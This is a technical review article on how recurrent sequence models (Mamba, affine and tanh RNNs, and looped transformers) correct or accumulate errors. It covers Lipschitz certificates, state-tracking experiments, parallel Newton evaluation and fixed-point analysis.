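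Mamba's released code keeps aₜ but replaces the weight 1 − aₜ on the target with λΔₜ, which is always larger. The new state is still a weighted average of the old state and an enlarged target, and the enlargement grows with the timescale. Humphries and Midgley extend their theorem to this version. The extended theorem requires an upper limit on the timescale but still no lower limit. If λΔₜ never exceeds 1, the bound for the example above rises from 0.21 to about 0.50.

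### A test on order-book data

A stock exchange's order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell. The book changes continually, so a model that tracks it may run for far longer than any sequence in its training data. Humphries and Midgley trained a small model with two Mamba blocks on one day of order-book records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The model uses 100 successive records to predict the price change over the next 100. Each block has 2,048 cells, plus layers that compute the cells' inputs and combine their outputs.

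One version was trained with Mamba's softplus timescale and another with a timescale that always lies between 0.001 and 0.1. The bounded version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual price changes, so it had learned something.

Humphries and Midgley certify a block for every possible input by using its initial layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a standard mean and spread, so that they always lie in a known set. They then calculate the range of values this set can produce at each later stage, including the range of z and hence of the timescale. In the softplus version, z could fall to about −48, so the smallest certified floor was 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ in one block and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the other. A cell with λ = 1 would take more than 10²⁰ steps to halve an error at the lower floor.

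The certificates state how much any output of a block can change for each unit of change in its normalised inputs, in the limit of small changes. For comparison, Humphries and Midgley computed a second set of certificates that measure the change in the timescale by its difference, as Cao and colleagues do:

| Version and block | Ratio, any length | Difference, 5,000 steps, no floor | Difference, any length, certified floor |
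|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, first | 9.3 × 10⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁸ |
| Bounded, second | 6.1 × 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Softplus, first | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Softplus, second | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10²² |

In the bounded version, the difference-based certificates are tighter for about the first eight steps. In the softplus version, they are looser at every length, and their floors are far too small to help.

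Even the better certificates are too loose to be of practical use. A value of 9.3 × 10⁶ means that changing the normalised inputs by a millionth might change an output by as much as 9. To measure the blocks' actual sensitivity, Humphries and Midgley used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging small changes to four stretches of data that the model had not seen in training. The certificates were between 3 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ times the largest sensitivities they found.

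The attacks may have missed larger changes, but probably not changes larger by that factor. The attacks do support the claim that sensitivity hardly depends on length. When the sequences grew from 10 to 5,000 steps, the largest change found rose by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, partly because the search covers more positions in longer sequences. The certificates based on differences without a floor rose at least 445-fold over the same range.

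### Where the certificates lose accuracy

Humphries and Midgley also compared the certified change after each stage of a block with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. These are the results for the first block of the bounded version:

| Stage | Certified change divided by largest measured change | Increase at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the cells | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Coefficient B | 134 | 16 |
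| Target | 537 | 4 |
| State of the cells | 15,400 | 29 |
| Readout | 324,000 | 21 |
| Gate and output projection | 46,500,000 | 144 |

Across all four blocks, the certificate loosens most at the gate and output projection, by a factor of 98 to 147, compared with 18 to 39 at the recurrence and 14 to 29 at the readout. The output projection sums 128 channels, and the certificate must cover the case where every channel takes its worst value, with the most harmful sign, at the same time. These ratios overstate the looseness because they compare the certificate with random perturbations, which rarely come near the worst case. At the output, the ratios to random perturbations are larger than the ratio to the attacks.

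Tightening the bound for a single cell would therefore achieve little, because it is already within a factor of about 2 of the proved limit for small changes, whereas the bound for the whole block is off by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more.

A bound around a known input is far tighter. For each recorded sequence, Humphries and Midgley used the actual values at every stage to follow a small perturbation through the block. This replaces the worst-case distance of 2M between state and target in the recurrence with the actual distance. For changes of up to 0.0001, the bound was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. Measuring timescales by their ratio made almost no difference here, because when the timescale is known, a small difference can be converted directly into a ratio and back.

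The local bound covers only small changes to recorded sequences. An engineer could use it to check how much a sensor error might have affected a particular prediction, but it gives no guarantee for future data.

The certificates for every input are also limited because they cover each block separately, not the whole model, and start from the normalised inputs. Layer normalisation can amplify changes in the raw inputs. It amplified them by a factor of at most 3.9 at the inputs the bounded version received, but the factor is about 653 for a constant input, and a certificate for raw inputs would have to allow for this larger factor.

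They also assume exact arithmetic. A computer makes a rounding error at every step, and in the slowest cells of the bounded version these errors can add up to about 1,100 times the error from a single step. For input changes of a millionth, the possible rounding error exceeded the certified change of the state in about half the cells. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest values of aₜ round to exactly 1. The computed update is then no longer a weighted average, so the proof doesn't apply.

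### Why Mamba-3 needs a different proof

Mamba-3, a version published in 2026, has a complex-valued state, and each step can rotate the state in the complex plane as well as shrink it. Mamba-3 includes rotation partly because earlier versions of Mamba fail at tracking discrete states. Rotation does not change the length of an error, so an error in the state alone still doesn't grow as long as the factor that multiplies it has magnitude at most 1.

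But the new state is no longer a weighted average of the old state and a target, so the argument for changed inputs fails. In an ordinary cell with aₜ = 0.999, changing the timescale by 1% changes aₜ by about 0.00001. If the complex factor has size 0.999 and a changed input alters its angle by 0.01 radians, the factor changes by about 0.01, which is ten times the fraction of the state that decays in that step (0.001). Errors could then enter the state faster than they fade. Humphries and Midgley leave extending their theorem to such updates for future work.

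### Decay erases context as well as errors

As in the plain networks described earlier, stored information in a Mamba cell fades at the same rate as errors. Selection makes this rate depend on the input, but the same rate applies to all of a cell's contents. Timescales near zero on irrelevant inputs preserve earlier information and earlier errors equally well, and a single input with λΔₜ = 5 removes 99.3% of both.

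A floor on the timescale guarantees that the model recovers from errors, but it equally limits memory. In the bounded order-book model, the slowest cell has λ = 0.912 and a timescale of at least 0.001. An error in any cell's state therefore shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 5,050 steps, and so does the contribution of anything the cell had stored when those steps began. Without a floor, the model can in principle hold information for longer, but it loses this guarantee.

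In practice, Mamba often forgets too much. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) argues that state-space models, with or without selection, are inherently biased towards recent inputs because each step can only reduce what earlier steps contributed. In a retrieval test, a large Mamba-based language model lost distant content once the text exceeded its memory capacity. The same paper reports that Mamba is more susceptible to disturbances of nearby input tokens. Researchers have also found that short inputs can overwrite earlier context in Mamba-based models.

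## Tracking discrete states, where affine updates cannot correct errors

State tracking tasks require a model to hold an exact value throughout a sequence and update it at every step. The simplest example is parity, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The model has to store only one bit, but if an error flips that bit, every later answer is wrong.

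A harder example follows the order of three objects. Each input is an instruction to swap two of them:

| Step | Instruction | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ABC |
| 1 | swap the first two | BAC |
| 2 | swap the last two | BCA |
| 3 | swap the first two | CBA |

If the first two instructions came in the opposite order, the arrangement after step 2 would be CAB instead of BCA, so counting the swaps of each kind is not enough. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways. These rearrangements, together with the rule for combining two of them, form the symmetric group S₃.

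No contracting model can do this for long, because runs that start from ABC and BAC must stay apart under the same instructions. But small errors must fade, or they could eventually move the state to the wrong stored value. A robust tracker therefore needs local contraction, as in the one-bit tanh cell.

### The theorem on affine updates

Mamba and many other recent sequence models use an affine recurrence,

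hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ),

in which the matrix A and the vector b may depend on the input but not on the state. Such a model can in principle track S₃ perfectly, and Gonzalez proves the same for every finite group. Store ABC as the vector (1, 2, 3) and let each instruction swap two entries, which is multiplication by a matrix of 0s and 1s. The three instructions in the table then produce (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1).

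Now suppose a fault changes the starting vector to (1.2, 1.8, 3). The same instructions produce (1.8, 1.2, 3), (1.8, 3, 1.2) and (3, 1.8, 1.2). The error moves from entry to entry but keeps its size. The nearest stored vector is still the right one, but three such faults would have changed the starting vector to (1.6, 1.4, 3), which is closer to BAC than to ABC.

A cleverer choice of A and b doesn't help, as Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every symbol where it was, such as the same swap twice. One affine update after another is again an affine update, so the whole sequence maps h to Ãh + b̃ for some matrix Ã and vector b̃. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the stored vectors. A perfect tracker must return each of them to itself, so

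Ãc₁ + b̃ = c₁ and Ãc₂ + b̃ = c₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Ã(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂. The same holds for every other pair, so Ã leaves all differences between stored vectors unchanged, along with every combination of those differences. These combinations make up what Chung and colleagues call the symbolic subspace. If an error δ lies in it, then

Ã(c₁ + δ) + b̃ = c₁ + δ,

and the error comes back at full size. Errors in other directions may shrink, but the symbolic subspace contains exactly the directions that lead from one stored vector towards another.

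A trained network may use several hidden vectors for one symbol. Chung and colleagues extend the proof to this case by applying it to the average vector of each symbol. The extension doesn't cover symbols with the same average vector.

Decay doesn't reduce errors relative to the distance between the stored values, because it shrinks both at the same rate. For example, a one-number parity tracker can store "even" as 1 and "odd" as −1, multiplying by −1 when it reads a 1 and by 1 when it reads a 0. If we scale these factors to −0.9 and 0.9, errors shrink by a tenth at each step, but the distance between the stored values also shrinks, from 2 to 0.01 in 50 steps. Adding a constant b shifts both values equally, so it can't restore the distance.

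### How a state-dependent update corrects errors

The tanh cell can correct errors because its slope varies with the state. It tracks parity if its update is tanh(2hₜ₋₁) when the input is 0 and tanh(−2hₜ₋₁) when the input is 1.

An input of 0 must leave both stored values unchanged, so the average slope of the update between them must be exactly 1. An affine update has the same slope everywhere, so its slope is also 1 at the stored values, and errors there do not shrink. The tanh update is steep halfway between the stored values and nearly flat at each one, so small errors shrink while the two values stay apart.

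For a vector state, the corresponding condition is that the Jacobian of the whole sequence has a norm below 1 on the symbolic subspace at every stored vector. A nonlinear update can meet this condition, but not every one does. Chung and colleagues trained one-layer networks on S₃ with other functions in place of tanh. ReLU, maximum, minimum and a function that sorts pairs of entries worked as well as tanh. Layer normalisation and rescaling the state to length 1 failed, although neither is affine. Chung and colleagues suggest that rescaling the whole vector treats nearly all directions alike, so it can't shrink errors selectively, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

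### Why affine trackers last only so long

The theorem describes a perfect tracker, and training produces an approximate one. Each time the inputs return to the same symbol, the model's imperfections add a small residual to the state. Chung and colleagues show that these residuals simply add up in the symbolic subspace. After n returns,

eₙ = e₀ + η₀ + η₁ + … + ηₙ₋₁,

where e is the error in the subspace and η is the residual at each return. This is the earlier error recursion with L = 1.

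How quickly the sum grows depends on whether the residuals point the same way. If the closest stored values are 1 apart and every residual is 0.001 in the same direction, the state reaches the midpoint between two stored values after 500 returns. Independent residuals with random signs would partly cancel, and their sum would typically grow only with the square root of n.

The weights alone don't reveal this horizon, partly because the model may also carry errors from outside the symbolic subspace into it, which the theorem doesn't restrict. Chung and colleagues instead measure two distances in the trained model's output layer. The spread R is the average distance between a state's output and the mean output for its symbol. The separation M is the smallest distance between the mean outputs of two symbols. Their ratio is

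q = R/M.

When q is below ½, a state at the average distance from its own symbol's mean is closer to that mean than to any other. An affine tracker can fail because q is too high when testing begins, or because q starts low and rises as errors accumulate.

### Training to length 60, testing to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues tested these predictions on parity, counting modulo six, and S₃. Each input was a random group element, which for S₃ means one of the six rearrangements. Training began with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length whenever accuracy stayed at 95% or more for five epochs, up to a length of 60. The table gives the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was still at least 90%. Each entry is the best of 81 runs with different settings and random seeds. The one-layer result comes first and the two-layer result second. "Fail" means that the model didn't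 complete training at length 60. "60" means that it did, but its accuracy was below 90% at every longer test length.

| Model | Parity | Modulo six | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | fail / 60 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | fail / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / fail | 200 / 100 | fail / fail |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | fail / 100 | fail / 200 |
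| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Only the last two models have state-dependent updates. Negative Mamba is a version of Mamba whose decay factors may be negative, and AUSSM rotates its state without shrinking it. Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct keep a matrix as their state and can erase or reverse its content along chosen directions. The token-gated RNN multiplies its recurrent term by a gate that depends on the input. The state-gated RNN differs only in that its gate also depends on the previous state, so comparing these two isolates the effect of state dependence better than any other comparison in the table.

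Being able to represent a task was evidently not enough. AUSSM can in theory count modulo six with exact rotations, but it counted correctly for at most 200 steps. State dependence wasn't always enough either, since a one-layer tanh network whose recurrent matrix had rank 2 failed to learn the same task.

Several affine models lasted for 1,000 steps on parity. Parity has only two stored values, so an error can change sign at every 1 in the input without shrinking and still leave the answer correct, as long as it stays below half the distance between them. Larger groups allow less error. If the stored values are evenly spaced on a circle, the limit is 90 degrees for two values and 30 degrees for six. No affine model lasted more than 400 steps when counting modulo six.

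The two-layer token-gated RNN is the exception that is harder to explain. It lasted 1,000 steps on S₃ with one random seed, but the other two seeds averaged 200 with the same settings. Both state-dependent models reached 1,000 on every seed. The theorem also doesn't directly rule out the token-gated RNN's 1,000-step result. It treats a layer's inputs as fixed, but the second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's state, so the joint update of the two layers is not affine.

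### Noise injected at step 20

To observe error correction directly, Chung and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the hidden states of one-layer S₃ models at step 20. They compared each perturbed run with an unperturbed run on the same inputs. The table gives the median size of the remaining difference relative to the injected noise, measured at the longest length each model could handle, or at step 60 for the two models that never learned the task.

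| Model | Measured at step | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated RNN | 500 | 400 billion |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 0.000005 |

The state-dependent networks removed almost all of the noise within a few dozen steps. The three Mamba variants reduced it slowly through their decay factors, which also act on the stored information. The token-gated RNN amplified the noise enormously but still answered at least 90% of the S₃ questions correctly at step 500. Its stored values also moved apart, so the ratio of the noise's spread to their separation stayed comparatively steady. The distance between two runs is therefore a poor guide to whether a tracker works unless we also know how far apart its stored values are.

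The ratio q follows the failures much better. It stayed below ½ in the state-dependent networks. In Mamba and Mamba-3 it was above ½ from the start of testing, and in Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN it rose above ½ before accuracy fell below 90%. Across 107 affine S₃ runs that completed training and later crossed the threshold, the logarithms of the crossing time and the longest length passed had a correlation of 0.87. At that length the median q was 0.97, so the trained output layers tolerated about twice the spread the threshold allows.

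This supports the account of gradual accumulation, but the strong correlation is not surprising because q is close to a direct measure of how readable the answers are. A more specific result is that, in Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN, most of the spread was initially outside the symbolic subspace, but the part inside became larger near the point of failure.

### What the synthetic tasks leave out

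The largest group that Chung and colleagues tested has 12 elements, and every input in their tasks specifies exactly which rearrangement to apply. A program that tracks variables in code or characters in a story must first work out what each line or sentence changes. Chung and colleagues propose bracket matching, code execution and board-game moves as next steps, and describe success on groups as necessary but not sufficient for such problems.

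Groups are also unusually hard for affine models because every rearrangement can be undone, so no input ever makes the old symbol irrelevant. Many practical updates do make the old value irrelevant, such as a line of code that assigns a new value to a variable. An affine model can then set the matching part of A to zero, which discards the old value along with its errors. The theorem applies only while the model has to keep all the symbols distinct, so an affine tracker could stay accurate for much longer on tasks with frequent resets, though the experiments don't test this.

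### Evaluating nonlinear recurrences in parallel

Designers accept affine updates largely because they make training fast. Two successive affine updates combine into one, with matrix A₂A₁ and vector A₂b₁ + b₂. A parallel computer can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of steps, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, processes 100,000 steps in about 17 rounds. Two tanh updates don't combine into one tanh update, so for a long time the only practical way to run a tanh network was one step at a time.

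A newer approach guesses all the hidden states at once and corrects them with Newton's method. Each pass linearises the update around the current guess and solves

new hₜ = f(old hₜ₋₁, xₜ) + Jₜ(new hₜ₋₁ − old hₜ₋₁),

where Jₜ is the Jacobian at the old guess. This is an affine recurrence in the new states, so a parallel scan can solve it. The method always reaches the exact answer within T passes for a sequence of length T, but it saves time only if it needs far fewer.

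Gonzalez and colleagues connect the number of passes to the largest Lyapunov exponent λ. If λ is negative, a guess that nearly satisfies the update at every step must be close to the true run. The distance is at most a/(1 − exp λ) times the total mismatch, where a allows for transient growth. This bound has the same form as the ceiling ε/(1 − L) and doesn't depend on T. If λ is positive, the corresponding factor grows exponentially with T, so a guess can nearly satisfy every update while most of its states are wrong. For negative λ, the number of passes grows like log T and each pass takes O(log T) time, so the total time is O((log T)²).

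This result requires the bound on the Jacobians to hold at the guesses the method passes through as well as on the true run. For Newton's method alone, the general proof also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with T, and if it does, the bound on the number of passes grows in proportion to T. Gonzalez and colleagues can remove the factor when every step shrinks errors to less than a third of their size. For weaker contraction, their guarantee requires using gradient descent to get close to the solution before switching to Newton's method. In their experiments, Newton's method worked without this first stage. On a 100-unit network and 1,000 steps, Newton's method was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation when λ was negative, and ten to a hundred times slower when the network was chaotic.

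A good state tracker usually has a negative exponent, because its states stay near stored values, where errors shrink. The two-well system described earlier is similar, and its number of passes grew more slowly than the sequence length. But a tracker has steep regions between its stored values, so a poor guess can violate the condition on the Jacobians. Suppose the tanh cell starts at its upper stored value, +0.96, and reads only 0s, but the first guess puts every later state at the lower stored value, −0.96. According to the formula, each pass soon corrects the sign of only about two more states, so 1,000 steps would take roughly 500 passes. A first guess of zero everywhere needs only a few passes, because the linearised update carries the sign forward. But that update also doubles the state at every step, so the values exceed the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers after about 130 steps.

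The Jacobians add to the computation. For a network with d units, each Jacobian has d² entries, and multiplying two of them takes on the order of d³ operations. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) redesigned GRU and LSTM cells so that their Jacobians have a simpler structure. Three Newton passes were then enough in all their cases, and evaluation was up to 665 times faster than naive step-by-step evaluation. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to contraction, which Danieli and colleagues encourage by limiting the norms of the weight matrices. If such a limit makes a cell contract everywhere, the cell can't track states indefinitely, so three passes may not be enough for networks that can.

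The advantage is smaller for networks without that structure. In one test in *Parallel Broyden Methods for Efficiently Evaluating Nonlinear State Space Models* (2026), a method that approximates the Jacobians was 7 times faster than step-by-step evaluation at 100,000 steps and 5.5 times faster than Newton's method. Newton's method was therefore only about 30% faster than step-by-step evaluation. Approximations that save compute can fail badly on tracking tasks. When Gonzalez expressed a task of tracking five objects as an affine recurrence, Newton's method solved it in one pass, but methods that kept only the diagonal of each Jacobian, or replaced it with a fixed matrix, needed nearly T passes.

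There is also a theoretical reason to expect the gap to last. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the depth of the circuits needed to simulate each kind of network, meaning the number of operations that must happen one after another. Affine networks need only slightly more depth than transformers. Nonlinear networks with limited numerical precision probably need a depth of order (log T)² for a sequence of T steps, which is 16 to 20 times log T when T is between 64,000 and a million. This extra depth gives nonlinear networks additional ability. In the paper's experiments, only they did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

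The efficiency argument for affine updates is therefore weaker than it was, but it still holds. An affine model needs one exact scan whatever its dynamics, while a nonlinear model needs several scans, suitable Jacobians and a check that the passes converge. The difference matters during training and when a model processes a long input that is already available. It disappears when a model generates one element at a time, because both kinds must then run sequentially. Chung and colleagues suggest either training nonlinear networks in parallel or mixing affine layers with nonlinear or attention layers. In a mixed model, only some layers would need the slower method.

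## Looped transformers that refine a latent state

The networks described so far apply their update once for each element of a sequence. A looped transformer applies its update many times to the same input. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of different blocks, each of which lets the positions in the sequence exchange information through attention and then processes each position separately. A looped transformer reuses one block, or a small group of them, so depth becomes a recurrence:

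hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, e).

Here t counts loops, h is the latent state across all positions, and e is the encoded input, which is the same in every loop. After T loops, a final group of layers turns the state into predictions. Extra loops add computation without adding weights, so the model could in principle run more of them on harder problems.

### How a unique fixed point removes errors

Suppose that, for a given e, the block multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one state h* that the block leaves unchanged, and each loop reduces the distance to h* to at most L times its previous value. If a fault changes the state at loop 5, the remaining loops still converge toward the same h*. With L = 0.8, at most about 1% of the error remains after twenty further loops. An error of size ε in every loop shifts the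 final state by at most ε/(1 − L), as in the earlier recursion. However, an error in e moves h* itself, so additional loops cannot correct it.

Compressing a looped model's weights adds a small error to every loop. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) reduced the weights of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped puzzle solver, to 2 bits each. The compressed version solved 14% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 48% at full precision. But in compressed models that still settled, running more loops didn't widen the gap with full precision, which is more consistent with compression shifting the state they settle into than with errors accumulating over loops.

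A contracting loop has to keep receiving its input for its fixed point to depend on that input. The loop h ← 0.5h + e settles at 2e, while h ← 0.5h settles at 0 even if it starts from e. Labovich (2026) proves a more general version in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. If a smooth loop receives the input only at the start, its fixed points are isolated for almost all choices of weights, and the input can only affect which of them the loop reaches. If the loop receives the input at every step, a stable fixed point can vary smoothly with the input and still be independent of small changes in the starting state. This result is local and doesn't show how large an error the loop can recover from.

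### Proving that a loop contracts

Many looped models simply add the input to the state, so that h ← S(e + h) for some block S. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, shows that this is a known method for finding fixed points, called Halpern iteration. With z = (e + h)/2 and T(z) = S(2z), the update becomes

z ← ½e + ½T(z),

which contracts whenever the Lipschitz constant of T is below 2. This seems to allow a block that stretches distances, but T's constant is twice that of S, so the condition is the same as requiring S itself to contract. Adding the input can't make an expanding block safe.

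The hard part is bounding the block's Lipschitz constant, because ordinary attention has no finite constant over all possible states. Pethick obtains one by normalising the inputs, limiting the weights and using a form of attention in which every position gives and receives the same total attention. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) restructures a model whose output is the fixed point of a layer, so that the layer's constant is below 1 by design.

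Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, proves that a single attention head is contractive under a condition that is easier to satisfy when attention is spread over many positions. The proof assumes limits on the sizes of the input, the state and one weight matrix. However, the theorem covers a loop that replaces the old state with the head's output, while the model Lam trained adds the output to the old state. With this addition, the bound no longer implies contraction.

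### Bounded states that never settle

Most looped language models have weaker guarantees. Consider the loop

h ← 0.5h − 3 tanh(5h).

The second term is never larger than 3 in magnitude, so a state that starts between −6 and 6 stays there. The loop has a fixed point at 0, but it ends up alternating between 2 and −2. If we replace the second term with + tanh(2h), the loop settles near 2 or −2 depending on where it starts, like the one-bit cell. Both kinds of behaviour are possible when the state is bounded, but not when the loop is a contraction.

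Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, wanted to stop the state from exploding during training. They wrote the loop as

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Be + R(hₜ, e),

where R contains the transformer layers, and analysed the linear system that remains without R. In their experiments, runs that diverged had learned a matrix A with spectral radius of at least 1. Parcae therefore makes A diagonal and computes each entry as exp(−Δ exp(a)), with Δ positive, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever value training gives to a. Mamba's decay factors have a similar form.

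The constraint allowed training at a wider range of learning rates. An unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest of five learning rates, and a version that normalised the state trained at the lowest two. Parcae trained at all five, the highest of which was five times the lowest. With 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 11.42, compared with 11.95 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Extra loops at test time stopped helping near the average number used in training.

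Prairie and colleagues' stability analysis covers only the linear part. Both one-number loops above satisfy their constraint, since the factor on the old state is 0.5. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, works out what the constraint guarantees for the full nonlinear loop in a small variant of Parcae:

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + f(hₜ, e).

Buehlmaier calls the retained part Ahₜ the carry. Layer normalisation inside the block limits the length of f to a constant B, so if the largest entry of A is ρ, the state's length ends up at or below B/(1 − ρ). Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a fixed point. Neither result shows that the fixed point is unique or that the loop reaches it.

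### Spectral radius and operator norm at the fixed point

To see whether such loops settle, Buehlmaier ran networks with random weights for up to 20,000 loops. Each network had 32 channels and 16 positions, so its state contained 512 numbers. Buehlmaier counted a fixed point as verified if one more loop would change the state by less than a billionth of its length, then computed the 512-by-512 Jacobian at that point. Its eigenvalues gave the spectral radius, and its largest singular value gave the operator norm, which is the most that one loop can stretch a small error. Repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Jacobian gave the same results to within 0.008 for the radius and 0.0004 for the norm.

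The table shows results for ten networks at each carry, with the same carry in every channel. The last two columns describe one of the ten.

| Carry | Did not settle | Mean spectral radius of those that settled | Spectral radius, one network | Operator norm, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 10 | 0.841 | 0.928 | 1.735 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 0.896 | 0.901 | 1.481 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 0.947 | 0.968 | 1.302 |
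| 0.9 | 2 of 10 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.041 |
| 0.95 | 2 of 10 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 1.018 |

A spectral radius below 1 means small errors near the fixed point eventually die out. An operator norm of 1.481 means some errors first grow by 48% in a single loop, so these loops are not contractions in ordinary length. This is the same transient growth as in the two-coordinate matrix, whose errors grew nineteenfold before decaying. The linearised loop does contract near each fixed point in some other metric, but Buehlmaier doesn't have one that works for all the states a loop passes through.

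The norm falls as the carry ρ rises because a loop that retains more settles at a longer state vector. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of that vector, so the same error has less effect on the block. At the fixed points, the block's sensitivity was about 2.5(1 − ρ), so the loop can stretch an error by a factor of at most about ρ + 2.5(1 − ρ). This bound is 1.75 at a carry of 0.5 and 1.15 at 0.9, and it never falls below 1.

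A high carry also slows recovery. At the mean spectral radii in the table, a small error eventually halves every 4 loops with a carry of 0.3, but only every 57 with a carry of 0.95. One slow channel is enough to cause this. When Buehlmaier raised the carry of a single channel from 0.5 to 0.99, the time to settle rose from 168 loops to 1,535. At a carry of 0.9, widening the networks from 32 channels to 256 also shrank the average gap between the spectral radius and 1 from 0.021 to 0.006, and raised the share of networks that didn't settle from 17% to 29%. Language models have thousands of channels, though trained weights may behave differently from random ones.

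### An answer that appears before convergence

Buehlmaier also trained networks on a copying task. The first position contains one of 14 symbols, and the network has to reproduce it several positions later. Each position can attend only to itself and the one before it, so the symbol moves one position per loop. With six blank positions in between, the symbol takes seven loops to arrive. During training, the answer was always read after eight loops.

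The trained network's accuracy was 100% after 8 loops, 89% after 9 and 42% after 10. From 12 loops onwards it was no better than chance, about 7%. The state still settled, which took around 60 loops on the two inputs that Buehlmaier examined. Training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72, but the trained output layer could no longer decode the answer from the settled state.

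If an error enters such a model at loop 5 and the model answers at loop 8, the error's effect on the answer depends on the three Jacobians in between. Stability at the fixed point therefore doesn't guarantee that the effect is small. At the loop-8 state, the Jacobian's operator norm was 2.98 for one input and 2.62 for the other, so one more loop could almost triple a small error.

Networks trained with the carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0 all learned the task, so the nonlinear block can relay the symbol between loops without the carry. A network trained with a carry still depended on it, and setting the carry to zero after training reduced accuracy to 14%.

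The narrow window results partly from training at a single depth. When Buehlmaier varied the depth between 7 and 16 loops during training, accuracy stayed high within that range but dropped at other depths. Final accuracy after 8 loops was 94% with one random seed and 66% with another. In this setting, networks with a carry of 0.02 or 0 learned nothing, possibly because the carry makes optimisation easier.

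Errors can be permanent when each loop performs the next step of a calculation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested a looped transformer meant to produce one intermediate result per loop. In one set of 64 runs, every run made a mistake, on average around loop 7. In 22 of them, later results were occasionally correct, but no run recovered permanently or reached the right final answer. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reported better results on Rule 30, a fixed rule that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. Some models whose state decayed from loop to loop stayed exact beyond the trained number of steps, while no model without decay did so reliably.

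### A model that stops when it has settled

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, designed a model whose answer should be at the fixed point. Their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) has 7 million parameters and scales the state in two places. Inside the block, each attention or feed-forward layer f computes

z ← α₁z + β₁f(norm(z)),

and between loops the model mixes in the input x again:

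z ← α₂z + β₂x.

In a block with n such layers, a fraction α₂α₁ⁿ of the old state survives a whole loop, and β₂ is set to 1 − α₂α₁ⁿ. With a matching choice of β₁, Movahedi and colleagues prove that the state stays bounded if every layer's output does. They also prove that the loop contracts if α₂λ < 1, where λ is the block's Lipschitz constant. But training adjusts the α values and nothing limits λ, so FPRM has a bounded state but may not meet this condition for contraction. Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the state oscillates on some inputs.

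To stop the oscillation, they move only a fraction η of the way from the current state to the block's output. This damping leaves every fixed point unchanged and turns an eigenvalue μ of the Jacobian into 1 − η(1 − μ). In the alternating loop above, setting η = 0.1 changes the slope at 0 from −14.5 to −0.55, and the loop settles at 0. Damping can't stabilize a fixed point if an eigenvalue's real part is 1 or more. At the same η, an eigenvalue of 1.2 becomes 1.02, so errors still grow. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar interpolation in language models and proves, under certain assumptions, that it bounds the state and reduces the worst-case growth of errors.

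FPRM stops looping once the residual falls below a tolerance, which was 0.1 in the tests of adaptive computation. The residual is the largest change that one undamped loop would make to any coordinate, relative to the largest coordinate of the result. If the residual stops improving, FPRM lowers η. This stopping criterion is loose even for a contracting loop, because the distance to the fixed point is only guaranteed to be at most the residual divided by 1 − L. With a residual of 10%, that bound is 20% if L = 0.5 and 100% if L = 0.9.

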